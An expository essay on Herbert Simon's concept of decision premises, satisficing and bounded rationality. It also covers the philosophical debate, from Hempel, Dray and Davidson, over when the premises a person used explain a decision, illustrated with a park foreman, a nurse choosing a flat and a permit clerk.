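# Decision premises and what it takes to explain a decision by them

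## Simon's question and the terms it needs

A decision premise is anything that someone takes as given when making a decision, such as a fact, a goal, a rule or an order. The idea comes from Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American political scientist who won the 1978 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and helped found artificial intelligence. In Simon's account, people reach decisions roughly as they reach conclusions, by reasoning from premises, and they can attend to only a few of the premises that bear on a choice. Anyone who wants to know why a person or an agency made a choice would then start by looking for the premises they used, but it is less clear when finding those premises explains the choice.

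Simon entered the University of Chicago in 1933 and had settled on the science of decision-making by the age of nineteen, according to *Brief Biography*, published by the operations research society INFORMS. He graduated in political science in 1936 and stayed on as research assistant to Clarence Ridley, who directed an association of city managers. His doctoral thesis grew into *Administrative Behavior* (1947, with a fourth edition in 1997), which describes organisations through the decisions their members make. He later turned to psychology and computing, and wrote programs to test his ideas about human thought. An obituary, *Remembering Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, traces a central idea of that later work to his early research on public administration, some of which concerned the playgrounds of Milwaukee, his home city.

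### The Milwaukee playgrounds

In 1934 and 1935 the Milwaukee school board and the city's public works department ran the public playgrounds jointly. Simon (1978) told the story in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*. The heads of the two agencies seemed to want the same things from the recreation programme, and neither seemed to be trying to take over the other's responsibilities. But they continually quarrelled over how much money should go to physical maintenance and how much to supervising children's play.

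According to Simon's economics textbooks, the administrators should have compared what one more dollar would achieve if spent on maintenance or on supervision, and moved money towards whichever achieved more until the two were equal. They did not do this, and Simon concluded that they could not. The comparison needs a production function, a schedule of how much recreation each mixture of spending yields, and nobody had a way to measure one. Each administrator had a rough idea of how a playground does good, and their ideas conflicted. The public works administrator saw a playground as a physical facility, a patch of green in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a social facility, where children played together and adults helped them.

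Simon did not write out the two sides' arguments, but they are easy to reconstruct. Both start from the premise that the programme exists to make life better for people in the city, but they differ on how a playground does this. Public works would argue that a playground does it by being a pleasant open place, which worn turf and broken fences spoil, so the next dollar should go to upkeep. Recreation would argue that a playground does it through play that adults organise, and that a tidy field with nobody to run the games does little for a child, so the next dollar should pay a play leader. Someone who accepts either set of premises has good reason to accept the conclusion that goes with it. Rechecking the reasoning would have helped neither side, because neither had made a mistake in it. Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, quotes Simon's later and more general statement that reasoning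 can begin only once it has premises.

The quarrel may also have come from self-interest, since each administrator's picture of a playground favoured his own department's budget. One observer had the impression that the two were not competing for power, but the account was retold in a lecture more than forty years later. In the same lecture, Simon granted that self-interest and the drive for power can shape which aims people adopt. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), an essay on his work, criticises *Administrative Behavior* for leaving out mixed motives and conflicts of interest. The pictures may have produced the budget requests, or the wish for a bigger budget may have produced the pictures, and the administrators' arguments would look the same on paper either way.

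### Decisions, facts and values

Simon used "decision" for any process that narrows the many things a person could physically do at a given moment to the one he does, whether or not he is aware of the process. An engineer who settles on a cantilever bridge after months of analysis has made a decision, and so has a typist who sees a letter on the page and hits the matching key by reflex.

Simon uses a park foreman to illustrate the premises that go into a decision. The foreman's alternatives are jobs such as cutting grass, planting, mending roads and clearing up. His values are the standards of appearance, cleanliness and usefulness for recreation that the law and the public set for him. His facts are budgets, work methods and unit costs. *Herbert A. Simon* (Simonsen, 1994), a set of lecture notes for computer science students, quotes the passage.

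Suppose a concert is due in the park on Sunday and the foreman has one crew for one morning. He takes it as given that the main lawn ought to be short for the concert. He also takes it as given that mowing will take the whole morning and that he has no money for overtime. He sends the crew to mow and leaves the flower beds until next week. If he had believed that mowing took an hour, he would have ordered both jobs.

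A factual premise is about how the world is or what an action will bring about, and a value premise is about what to achieve or avoid. The difference does not depend on certainty, since Simon calls values "ought's, however certain" and facts "is'es, however conjectural". If the foreman has guessed wrong about the mowing, his guess is still a factual premise. Anybody with a watch could correct it, but timing the work can't show that the lawn ought to be short.

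Factual and value premises are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. Simonsen reports that Simon arranged goals in a hierarchy, where each goal is an end for the level below it and a means for the level above, and that he conceded that a description in terms of means and ends does not cleanly separate facts from values. The foreman treats the short lawn as a goal, while the council treats it as a means to a park that people like to use, based on a possibly mistaken belief that people like short lawns.

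The same thing happened in Milwaukee. The two administrators shared a final aim but disagreed about what served it, so their disagreement was about facts. Neither could measure progress towards that aim, so each judged spending by a nearer goal he could observe. One looked for grounds in good condition and the other for supervised play. Simon called this subgoal identification. It made a disagreement about facts work like a disagreement about values in the agencies' daily business, and an outsider who asked each man what he was trying to achieve might well have heard two different answers.

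### Why the limits matter

In the classical theory of rational choice, as Simon described it, a decider must know every alternative open to him, know or be able to compute the consequences of each, be certain how he values those consequences now and later, and be able to compare them all on one consistent scale, however unlike they are. No foreman does all this before sending out the crew. Bounded rationality is reasoned choice under limits of knowledge, attention and computation. The foreman thinks of three or four jobs, uses rough estimates, and takes a plan that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. The idea of bounded rationality runs through Simon's 1947 book, but the phrase first appeared in print ten years later.

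Without these limits there would be little reason to study anyone's premises. Simon observed that if people were perfectly rational, their environment would fully determine what they did, and an economist could predict their behavior from a description of the environment alone. A real foreman takes in only a small part of the park, and another foreman in the same park may take in a different part. To explain what either foreman did, we have to find out which part that foreman took in.

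### What counts as a premise

In logic, a premise is a statement, true or false, from which other statements follow. Simon's premises also include much that is neither true nor false, such as orders. A worker whose foreman tells him to "mow the north field first" reasons from that order when he decides which gate to take the mower through. In his 1946 article *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon wrote that a subordinate accepts authority whenever he lets another person's decision guide his behaviour. A passage of *Administrative Behavior* that Simonsen quotes adds that the superior's decision becomes a premise of the subordinate's own choices, and that the subordinate does not stop to ask whether it is wise. He does this only within the range of orders he is willing to accept. In Simon's example, a secretary has no great preference for typing one letter over another, so she leaves the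 choice to her employer.

Habits of attention also influence decisions. If the foreman has to report every week on the state of the lawns but never on how many children came, he will notice long grass sooner than an empty playground, and he will consider the grass in his decisions without ever having judged it more important. Loyalty works similarly, since a person who identifies with a group weighs his options by their effect on that group. Training can supply both facts and values before a decision arises.

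Levinthal and Newark (2023), in *Putting the individual in the context of the organization*, use the term more narrowly, for the broad framework that people higher up in an organisation provide for those below. Their examples are Apple's design aesthetic, BMW's commitment to technical performance and the weight Patagonia gives to sustainability. Such a premise helps a product team settle trade-offs without dictating any one choice. They contrast it with choice architecture, the study of how details of presentation affect decisions, such as whether employees have to opt in to a pension scheme or opt out of it. The order to mow the north field first is too specific to fit their description, but it is a premise in the wider sense used here.

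If every influence on a choice is a premise, then saying that a man's premises explain his decision means little more than that something influenced him. Simon did not draw a sharp line between premises and other influences. The essay on his theories of organisations quotes a list in which he included skills, habits and reflexes that are no longer conscious among the limits on a person's rationality. Yet in the opening chapter of the same book, he treats the typist's reflex as a decision, and in some sense a rational one, because it serves a goal. A real difficulty for the account is whether she takes anything as given when her finger moves, or whether the reflex only replaces reasoning from premises.

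### Explaining, justifying and giving reasons

Explaining a decision is different from justifying it. A shopkeeper refuses to sell beer to a fifteen-year-old boy because he dislikes the boy's family. The law forbids the sale, so the refusal is right, or at least permitted. Citing the law therefore justifies the refusal but does not explain it, because the shopkeeper refused out of dislike.

A person who justifies a decision by a value premise can expect to be asked to justify that premise, which takes a further premise, and so on with no natural end. An explanation, by contrast, may stop at whatever the decider actually took as given, even if it was arbitrary, wicked or false.

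The reasons people give for a decision need not be the ones that influenced them. An operative premise is one that influenced the decision. A stated premise is one that the decider gives as a reason, whether or not it was operative. Suppose a woman turns down a dinner invitation and says that she has to work. She does have to work, but she would have gone anyway if her former husband had not been on the guest list. Her work is a stated premise, and his presence is an operative one. She is not necessarily lying, since she may believe that she declined because of work. An explanation is faithful when its stated premises are the operative ones.

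Documents raise the same problem. OnMilwaukee's *Urban Spelunking*, a local history column, quotes a 1932 report in which Milwaukee's public works department advised against finishing a playground yet. The stated premise was that the city had bought the land well before the neighbourhood needed a playground. The column adds that the city was short of money, and that building went ahead later in the decade once federal funds arrived. Money was therefore probably an operative premise, perhaps the main one, but this is not proof, because the neighbourhood may also have come to need the playground by then.

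Premises also differ in whether anyone wrote them down. A person learning to type uses a printed chart of the keyboard to find each letter. The chart is a written premise, one that somebody recorded in words, code or a diagram before the decision. After some months she can find the keys without looking at the chart. She now relies on a learned premise, one that she acquired through training or experience and may be unable to state. If someone asks her where the letter B is, she may have to move a finger to find out.

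A written premise is easy to read, but it may not have influenced any decision. The chart can hang on the wall for years after the typist has stopped using it, and a handbook may contain a rule that no employee reads. A learned premise also has to be identified first, and the person who holds it may not describe it accurately. The Milwaukee administrators had probably never written down what they thought a playground was. Simon inferred it from what they said and did, and then offered it as the reason they could not agree about money. On Simon's account, the recreation administrator wanted the next dollar to go to a play leader because he saw a playground as a social facility. When does naming his premises explain why he made this decision?

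## How premises lead to a decision in Simon's account

To get from premises to a choice, a person has to find options, test each one against the premises, and at some point stop looking. Simon said little in *Administrative Behavior* about how people do this. In his Nobel lecture, he conceded that the book had mostly treated bounded rationality as whatever falls short of omniscience, and that the theory still needed a positive description of how people choose. He had supplied much of that description in his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*.

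### From a distant aim to a test

Suppose a nurse has taken a job in a new city and needs a flat to rent. She wants a good life there for herself and her small son, but she can't measure that by viewing a flat, so she works down from that aim to things she can check. She takes home 2,400 a month, spends 1,300 on other expenses and wants to save 200, so she can pay at most 900 in rent. Her shift ends at twenty past five, the nurseries close at six, and she wants to fetch her son herself, so the journey home can take at most 40 minutes.

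The two limits are at the bottom of a chain of means and ends. Keeping the rent under 900 is a means of saving, which is a means to something else, such as a deposit on a house. In his Nobel lecture, Simon listed replacing a broad goal with nearer ones that people can observe and measure as one of the common ways to make an unmanageable decision manageable.

Once the nurse has her two limits, she can forget where they came from. This saves effort, but it can also lead to mistakes. If she gets a pay rise and doesn't redo the sum, she will go on turning down flats at 950. The limit of 900 would still explain her refusals, even though it is based on her old pay.

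### Searching and stopping

The classical theory of choice starts with a list of alternatives, but the nurse has to find hers. There may be two thousand flats for rent in the city, of which she will hear of twenty and view six. In Simon's account, she stops searching when a flat meets her aspiration level, which is a rent of up to 900 and a commute of up to 40 minutes. She views the flats one at a time and takes the first that meets both conditions, which makes her a satisficer.

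Simon took the idea of aspiration levels from psychologists, including Kurt Lewin, whose research had shown that people's standards rise and fall with experience. If every flat the nurse sees in her first month costs 1,000, she may start to think she could pay that after all. If she keeps finding decent flats at 700, she will probably become choosier.

She could also respond to failure by looking in suburbs she had ruled out. Simon thought that more persistent people widen the search, while others lower their standards. He had some informal evidence that people like to widen the search. He gave students and friends a problem about running a hot-dog stand, in which one option would lead to either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability nobody could compute. They were very reluctant to keep to the options the problem allowed, and tried to invent safer ones.

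### The model of 1955

The 1955 paper puts these ideas into symbols. Let X be the set of alternatives open to the decider, and K the smaller set she considers. Each alternative x may lead to any of a set of outcomes, O(x). A payoff function V gives each outcome o a value.

These elements are enough to state the classical rules of rational choice. A cautious decider picks the alternative whose worst outcome is the least bad. If she knows the probability P(o) of each outcome, she can pick the alternative with the highest expected payoff, which is the sum of P(o) × V(o) over all the outcomes in O(x). If she knows exactly what each alternative will lead to, she picks the one with the best outcome. All of these rules require her to know and calculate a great deal. Simon wrote that there was a "complete lack of evidence" that people can do, or actually do, such calculations in choices of any complexity.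 He added that he could not rule out that the unconscious is better at them.

His main simplification was to let V take only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. The decider then has two things to do:

1. Find a set G of outcomes that are all satisfactory, so that V(o) = 1 for every outcome o in G.
2. Find an alternative x, among those she considers, for which O(x) lies wholly inside G.

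If she finds such an alternative, and she is right about what it may lead to, she is certain of a satisfactory outcome.

If a man wants at least $15,000 for his house, V gives the value 1 to both $16,000 and $25,000, though he would surely prefer the higher price. Simon defended this simplification on the grounds that offers often come one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. He then only needs to know whether the current offer is acceptable. Even if the seller has a finer scale of value, V may be a good enough approximation to it.

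The simplification saves the decider a great deal of work, because she only has to investigate the alternatives that look as if they lead into G and check whether anything could go wrong with them. Simon tried this on two positions from the middle of a chess game. He roughly estimated that the rules allow about 10²⁴ ways of playing the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. He needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play when he looked only for moves that led to a clearly won position and then checked the opponent's replies.

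Most choices involve several standards that have no common unit, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job. The classical theory requires an exchange rate between them. Simon instead gave each outcome a separate payoff for each standard (V₁, V₂ and so on) and counted the outcome as satisfactory if every payoff reached its own minimum. The nurse therefore doesn't have to decide how many minutes of travel are worth 50 a month.

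Neither version guarantees that a satisfactory alternative exists, or that there is only one. When there are several, Simon supposed that people who examine alternatives in sequence take the first satisfactory one they find. Their choice then depends on the order in which they examine the alternatives, which he had no general way to predict. If a chess player has two moves that both force checkmate, he will play whichever he notices first, and Simon admitted that no theory could predict which that would be.

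### The same premises, two different flats

The nurse's agent has three flats to rent. Flat A costs 950 a month and is 20 minutes from the hospital. Flat B costs 880 and is 38 minutes away. Flat C costs 700 and is 15 minutes away.

She sees them in that order and rejects flat A because it is too expensive. Flat B meets both requirements, so she signs the lease and never sees flat C. If the agent had shown her flat C first, she would have taken it, even though her premises would have been the same.

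Flat C is cheaper and closer than either of the others, so anyone who had seen all three and cared only about rent and travel would take it, however they weighed the two. The nurse's two limits cannot explain why she lives in flat B rather than flat C, because both flats satisfy them. She lives in flat B because it came up before flat C and she stops at the first flat that meets both limits. Her rent limit is enough to explain why she doesn't live in flat A.

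We could perhaps count the stopping rule as another premise, since she took it as given that she would accept the first flat that was good enough. But the order of the viewings belongs in the explanation as a fact about her search, not as a premise, because she did not reason from it. The order may have depended on which tenants were at home that day, and she need not have known this.

The order matters less when the standards are tighter. With limits of 750 and 20 minutes, only flat C would pass, and the nurse would take it whatever order she saw the flats in, so long as she kept looking. Simon expected changing aspiration levels to push choices towards this condition, because people's standards rise in a good market until few options pass and fall in a bad one until at least one does. When exactly one option passes, somebody who knew the decider's premises could predict her choice without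 watching her search.

The model also requires that every possible outcome be satisfactory. Suppose the journey from flat B depends on a bus connection that fails one day in twenty, and that the journey then takes 55 minutes. The average is still under 39 minutes, but one possible outcome is now unsatisfactory, so under this rule the nurse should turn flat B down. If she applied the rule literally, she would never find a flat, because any bus may break down. She has to ignore some possibilities, so her choice also depends on which outcomes she treats as possible. That is another premise, which she would probably not think to mention if asked why she chose flat B.

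### Substantive and procedural rationality

Simon called a choice substantively rational if it is the right one for the decider's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational if the decider reached it in a sensible way. The nurse's choice of flat B is substantively poor, since flat C was available and better in both respects. But taking the first adequate flat is a sensible procedure when each viewing takes an afternoon and landlords won't hold a flat while she looks at others. A man who picks flat C at random from the listings makes a better choice than she does, but by a worse procedure.

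According to Simon, psychologists had found that people's choices depend on both the problem they face and the rules of thumb they use to search for a solution. He concluded that any theory that describes real decisions has to include the process of deciding.

For some purposes, though, the process makes no difference. Gary Becker, an economist who did not oppose the classical theory, pointed out in 1962 that people following many different decision rules, including irrational ones, will tend to buy less of a good when its price rises, because the higher price changes what they can afford. Simon quoted this against economists who took the fall in demand as evidence that consumers maximise. Becker's point also limits how much Simon could claim for process, because where every plausible procedure gives the same result, we can explain the result without knowing which one people used.

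A person who maximises may also be satisficing. Simon and three colleagues wanted to help companies keep production and employment steady while orders fluctuated. Solving the exact problem could require more computation than anyone could manage, so they assumed that all costs were quadratic, which made the best rule a simple linear one. This gave them the optimal decision for a simplified company and, at best, a satisfactory one for the real company. Simon regarded this as one way of satisficing. The other was to look for an adequate answer to a more realistic problem. One of the three colleagues, John Muth, took the same case of quadratic costs as a model of fully rational behaviour under uncertainty.

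### Satisficing and the cost of search

Many economists have treated satisficing as ordinary optimisation that includes the cost of searching. On their reading, the nurse stops at flat B because she expects another afternoon of viewing to cost her more than she would gain. George Stigler developed a theory of search along these lines in 1961, using the example of a second-hand car buyer who looks around until the cost of searching further equals the return.

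Simon had worked out a similar theory in the appendix to the 1955 paper. In his example, a man selling his house sets an acceptance price each day and sells if someone offers more. Simon showed that the best acceptance price for any day is the amount the seller can expect to get if he doesn't sell that day and sets all his later prices optimally.

Suppose he has three days and receives one offer each day, which is equally likely to be 12,000, 15,000 or 18,000. On the last day he must take the offer, which is worth 15,000 on average. On the second day he should therefore refuse 12,000, but he can accept 15,000 because waiting would bring him the same amount on average. At the start of the second day he can expect (18,000 + 15,000 + 15,000) ÷ 3 = 16,000, so on the first day he should accept only 18,000.

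This seller acts like a satisficer whose aspiration level falls from 16,000 to 15,000 and then disappears. But to find those levels, he has to know what offers he might receive on each remaining day and how likely each one is. Simon thought a seller without this knowledge would start with a high price, watch what people offered, and adjust the price until he received an offer he would accept, without calculating probabilities. In the Nobel lecture, Simon complained that theories like Stigler's make the decider's task harder, because a person who couldn't compute the best choice must now also compute how much a more accurate computation would be worth.

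The British economist Brian Loasby, in *Decision Premises, Institutions and Organisation*, also objects that the optimising reading assumes a complete set of information exists and that the decider acquires the best portion of it, given what information costs. Loasby suggests that Simon may have encouraged this reading by so often using chess as his example. The rules of chess specify the problem completely, even though nobody can compute the solution, but the nurse's problem has no such specification. After a year she may find that the neighbour's drum kit mattered more than anything else about the flat, though nobody had listed it as a consideration.

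An economist can reply that people need not do the calculation, so long as they behave as if they had. Simon accepted that in the long run, if people kept adjusting their aspiration levels, they might make the same choices as someone who optimised and took the cost of search into account. The two theories would then predict the same choices but explain them differently, and their predictions could still differ when circumstances change. If a house seller follows the optimal rule, he will cut his price as soon as he hears that buyers will be scarce next week. If he goes by the offers he has received, he will cut it only after some bad ones. We might have to watch the seller to find out which he is doing, because we may not be able to infer it from the final sale price.

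### Williamson's objection and Loasby's reply

Simon wanted students of organisations to use the decision premise as their basic unit of analysis. Oliver Williamson, an American economist who explained forms of organisation by the costs of making and managing contracts, knew Simon's work well but rejected this proposal. According to Loasby, Williamson argued in *The Mechanisms of Governance* (1996) that nobody had built a usable theory of organisational forms on decision premises, whereas transaction cost economics had clearly succeeded.

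Williamson (2002), in *The Theory of the Firm as Governance Structure*, was milder. He agreed that the decision premise matters for the study of choice, but thought the transaction was a better unit for the study of contracts. A theory also has to name the important ways its unit varies. For transactions, he named how far the parties have invested in assets that are worth less in any other use, how much disturbance the deal is exposed to, and how often it recurs. For example, a supplier might buy a die that stamps a metal part for one customer. The supplier could not easily use the die for anyone else, and the customer could not easily get the part elsewhere. Williamson predicted that as this mutual dependence grows, the two businesses will tend to come under one owner, which researchers can check.

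Simon's account has no comparable list for premises. Sorting premises into factual and value premises doesn't tell us which companies will merge with their suppliers. By 1978 Simon could point to several theories of the firm, including one by Richard Cyert and James March, in which companies aim for targets rather than maximum profit. These theories answer part of the objection, since a target is a kind of premise. But Simon's main contribution to them is the idea of satisficing, and they are not general theories of how premises produce decisions.

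Loasby begins his reply with Williamson's own work. When Williamson rejected satisficing, he chose one set of premises over another, which led him to a different theory. Loasby concludes that Williamson believed that economists choose their premises and that the choice matters, but made no room for the same choice by the people he was studying. Standard economics can ignore those people's premises because it treats premises as data that everyone has. In Loasby's view, people cannot derive their premises from their situation, because they cannot tell from it which of its features matter. They have to impose some premises and hope they are adequate, and they can go wrong even when they reason faultlessly from them.

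Loasby gives an example from the chemical company ICI. His colleague Frank Bradbury, who had recently joined one of its research departments, was listing compounds that might have commercial uses. Bradbury's manager glanced at the list and asked, "Where's the chlorine, Frank?" The division produced large quantities of chlorine as a by-product, and its researchers knew a lot about chlorine chemistry, so they took it as given that new products should use chlorine. Loasby also mentions that the top managers of major corporations, and a firm of technology consultants, once saw no reason why anyone would buy a photocopier, since a typist with carbon paper could already make copies.

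The chlorine premise explains why the chemists would pursue some compounds and neglect others. But both stories are anecdotes told in hindsight, and Loasby has no theory that would have predicted them. He proposes subjects for research, such as how specialists with different premises work together, and admits that there is no simple rule for choosing premises well. Williamson's objection is therefore a serious problem for explaining why firms take the forms they do. It is much less serious for explaining a single decision, because we can understand why the manager asked about chlorine without a general theory of the firm.

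### The dispute over facts and values

Simon argued in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983) that logic alone cannot justify any premises people impose. In the passage that Spender quotes, Simon wrote that reason cannot help people choose a course of action until they have two kinds of premises, which he called "should's" and "is's". Anyone who tries to justify either kind by logic only arrives at more premises, which they have also assumed.

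Simon had made the separation between facts and values central to his doctoral thesis. He learned something of logical positivism from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap at Chicago, and Spender notes that he also cited A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic*, the leading account of the doctrine in English. Positivists held that a statement is scientifically meaningful only if observation can test it, and that statements about values fail this test. In public administration, if the separation holds, elected politicians can choose the values while officials work out how to achieve them, and a science of administration can confine itself to the officials' part.

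The political scientist Dwight Waldo attacked Simon's distinction between factual and value premises in 1952. He argued that no decision is purely factual, because deciding means choosing between alternatives, and choosing brings in values. Herbert Storing, also a political scientist, renewed the attack in a long essay published ten years later.

Simon's account offers an answer to Waldo's argument because it sorts premises, rather than whole decisions, into facts and values. The foreman who sent his crew to mow the lawn reasoned from a value and several facts, and Simon would agree that the foreman could not have decided on the facts alone. The separation does not depend on positivism either. Spender reports that Simon came to think he might have misled readers by declaring himself a logical positivist, and that he later called himself a logical empiricist. The 1983 passage relies on a more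 modest claim, that we cannot work out what to do from facts alone, without adding something about what we want or ought to achieve.

A critic could still say that a single premise often mixes fact and value. The nurse's limit of 900 depends on her pay, which is a fact, and on her wish to save, which is a value. She can separate the two because she remembers doing the sum. A premise such as "this is a rough street" is harder to separate, because it both describes the street and condemns it. Her values also affect which facts she looks for, since she would not have timed the journey so carefully if she had no child to collect. According to Spender, Simon realised as a student, while writing about Milwaukee, that people's choice of values determined what the facts meant to them.

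So the distinction holds as a point of logic, but it may not help an observer sort a real person's premises into two lists. This is a greater problem for dividing work between politicians and officials than for explaining a decision. If the nurse turned down a flat because she thought the street was rough, we know why she turned it down, whichever list we put her premise on. The difference matters more to the agent who wants to change her mind. Showing her the burglary figures might work if she is afraid of being robbed, but won't if she just dislikes the look of the neighbours.

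## Arguments about when a premise explains a decision

A city office issues permits for street stalls. The clerk must refuse any application that is unsigned or arrives after 1 March. One arrives unsigned on 4 March. The clerk always checks the date first, so she sees that the application is late and refuses it without looking at the signature line. If it had arrived on time, she would have checked for a signature, found none and refused the permit anyway.

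Most people would say, correctly, that she refused it because it was late. It is hard to say why this is correct, since both defects justify the refusal. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, she had two normative reasons, which favoured refusing, but only one motivating reason, which guided her.

### The practical syllogism

Aristotle compared acting for a reason to drawing a conclusion. In a practical syllogism, one premise is about what is worth doing, and another is that a particular action would do it. The clerk's might go like this:

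1. The office should refuse late applications.
2. This application is late.
3. So the office should refuse this application.

In Simon's terms, the first line is a value premise and the second a factual one. Aristotle held that the conclusion of such reasoning is the action itself, so the clerk would complete the argument by stamping the form. Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher who revived the idea in the 1950s, used "desirability characteristic" for whatever makes an action look good to the person doing it. Refusing the form looks good to the clerk because it keeps to the deadline.

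The philosopher Donald Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, explains why the first premise has to express a value rather than just report a wish. Suppose a cook adds sage to a stew to improve the taste. The premises "The cook wants to improve the taste" and "sage will improve the taste" don't lead to any conclusion about what to do, but they do if we replace the first with "It is desirable to improve the taste."

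A syllogism with false premises can still make sense of an action. In another of Davidson's examples, a man who wants to fly to London, England, boards a plane marked "London" that is going to London, Ontario. His desire and mistaken belief explain why he boarded the plane marked "London", but not why he boarded a plane to Ontario, unless we add where the plane was really going. So premises explain an action only under some descriptions. If the late applicant is the mayor's nephew and the clerk doesn't know it, her premises explain why she refused a late application, but not why she refused the mayor's nephew.

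Practical syllogisms are too easy to construct. An observer could write one for the clerk that starts from the missing signature, and it would be as sound as the one about the date, even though she never went through it. She may even accept the premises of a syllogism for granting the permit, such as that the office should help people earn a living and that this permit would do so. Davidson points out that a practical syllogism only places an action under one reason, whereas people who deliberate have to weigh competing reasons. The syllogism gives a reason for the action, which the person may or may not have acted on.

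### Hempel's laws and Dray's principles

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel set a stricter standard in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). He held that an explanation of why something happened must give us good grounds for believing that it did happen, and he thought that this requires a general law. For example, we can explain why a copper rod got longer by saying that somebody heated it, because copper expands when heated.

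William Dray, a Canadian philosopher of history, had argued in 1957 that historians explain people's actions differently. They reconstruct a person's calculations and show that the action was the thing to do, given the situation as the person saw it. Such explanations also contain a general statement, but it is a principle about what to do in a certain kind of situation, not a law about what people do. Many readers want this kind of explanation from history. Someone who asks why a general retreated may want to know why retreating made sense to him, without caring whether other generals would have done the same.

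Hempel replied that a principle of this kind gives us grounds for believing that it would have been rational for the clerk to refuse the permit, but no grounds for believing that she refused it. Clerks sometimes let late forms through. He therefore replaced the principle with a law and added a premise about the person:

1. The clerk was in a situation of type C.
2. She was a rational agent.
3. In a situation of type C, any rational agent will refuse the permit.
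4. Therefore, she refused the permit.

The "situation" includes her aims and beliefs as well as the form on her desk. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets out a weaker version, in which a rational agent will only "probably" act this way.

Hempel seems right that the appraisal does not explain anything. If we doubt an explanation of the clerk's refusal, we want to know whether she was inclined to regard refusing as the thing to do, not whether it really was. Suppose she has granted five permits in a row, concludes that the next form must be defective, and refuses it unread. Her reasoning is bad, but we can understand why she refused.

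Hempel also argued that there is often no single rational choice. When people don't know how likely the outcomes are, a cautious person may compare options only by their worst outcomes, and an optimist only by their best. No agreed standard of rationality settles which of them is right. But this is a problem for Hempel's third line as well, because if rational people can differ, we can't say what every rational agent will do.

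Davidson had a more basic doubt about the law. People who are not very rational still act for reasons, so an explanation by reasons can't depend on rationality being one of the person's character traits. We could say instead that the clerk was rational about this form at this moment, but then the law may just be part of what we mean by acting rationally. Hempel answered that the assumption of rationality has content, because people often fail to act on the reasons they have. Davidson agreed, but saw no independent way to tell when they will fail.

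Davidson spent about three years on experiments testing whether people follow decision theory when they choose, and he came to doubt what such experiments show. He describes one in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman offered people in Jerusalem two choices. Almost everyone took $400 for certain over an even chance of $1,000. Almost everyone also preferred a one in ten chance of $1,000 to a one in five chance of $400.

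Let U be the value of a sum to the person choosing, with U(0) = 0. The first choice implies that U(400) is more than half of U(1,000). The second implies that 0.1 × U(1,000) is more than 0.2 × U(400), so U(400) is less than half of U(1,000). These can't both be true, so the theory appears to be false. But Tversky noted that winning nothing in the first choice also means having passed up a sure $400, which may feel worse than just winning nothing. If we count that as a different outcome, the contradiction disappears. So we can't test the theory until we have decided what people took the outcomes to be, which is a question about their premises.

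Davidson concluded that most of the information in such explanations comes from the beliefs and desires they attribute to a particular person. If we learn that President Ford compromised on an energy bill to please the voters, we learn a good deal about what to expect from Ford, but almost nothing about people in general. Similarly, we learn from the clerk's refusal how she will probably treat the next late form, but a clerk in another town may check the signature first.

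Hempel's standard also has trouble when there are two sufficient reasons. Suppose someone heats a copper rod while stretching it. Either the law about heating or the law about stretching can explain why the rod got longer, and Hempel held that each explanation is complete unless we want to know how much longer it got. This seems fair for the rod, since both heat and stress acted on it. But this clerk also refuses every unsigned application, so we could have predicted her decision from the blank signature line, which had no influence on it. Hempel could answer that an explanation by reasons has to cite her beliefs, and that she had no belief about the signature. This answer works for the case as it stands, but not if we change it slightly.

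### Having a reason and acting on it

Suppose the clerk had noticed the blank signature line as she took the form out of its envelope. She then started her usual checks, saw that the form was late and stamped it as refused, without thinking about the signature again. She knew that the form was both unsigned and late, and either premise would lead a rational clerk to refuse the permit, but she still refused it because it was late.

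A person can have a reason for an action, and do it, without that reason being why she did it. Davidson made this kind of case central to the subject in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". He took a reason for an action to consist of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. He argued that to say someone acted because of a reason is to say that the reason caused the action. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers of the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and Davidson was the main person who changed their minds.

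A. I. Melden, one of Davidson's opponents, described a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Melden thought we understand the movement from its setting. The driver is approaching a turn, knows he ought to signal and knows how. Davidson replied that this gives the driver a reason to raise his arm but does not show that he raised it for that reason, since he may have been waving to a friend.

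The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré objected that causes imply general laws, whereas saying that a man did something because someone threatened him doesn't imply that he would do it again in the same circumstances. Davidson answered that we can know that one thing caused another without knowing the law. When he sees a rock break a window, he is certain of the cause, although he can't predict which blows will break which windows. He thought that some law must cover the events, but perhaps only when we describe them in the terms of physics or neurology.

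Davidson admitted that his case for treating reasons as causes rested partly on the lack of a satisfactory alternative. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* objects that his supporters can explain why someone acted on one reason and not another only by saying that one was stronger, and that people who deny that reasons are causes can say this too. The objection weakens Davidson's argument but does little to explain the clerk's decision. She acted on the date because she checked it first and stopped there, not because she cares more about dates than about signatures, and it is hard to describe this without using causal terms.

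### Would she have decided differently?

If the operative premise is the one that caused the decision, we might try to find it by asking whether the clerk would have decided differently without it. The table gives her decision for each kind of form.

| Date | Signature | Clerk's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Missing | Refuses (the actual case) |
| In time | Missing | Refuses |
| Late | Present | Refuses |
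| In time | Present | Grants |

She would still have refused the form if it had arrived in time, because it was unsigned, or if it had been signed, because it was late. So according to this test, neither defect explains the refusal. We could treat the two defects as a pair, since the applicant would have got his permit if he had avoided both, but then the missing signature becomes part of the explanation even though it played no part in the decision.

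We could also ask why she refused the form at that exact moment. If it had been on time, she would have stamped it a few seconds later, after checking the signature. The date is then part of the explanation, but so would be a phone call that held her up for a few seconds.

The test works better if we hold fixed what she did and did not check. She didn't check the signature, so she would have accepted the form if it had been on time, and would still have refused it if it had been signed. The test now gives the right answer, but we had to know how she reached her decision before we could use it.

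The simple test is also too broad. She would not have refused the permit if the post office had lost the form, but the reliability of the post was not one of her premises.

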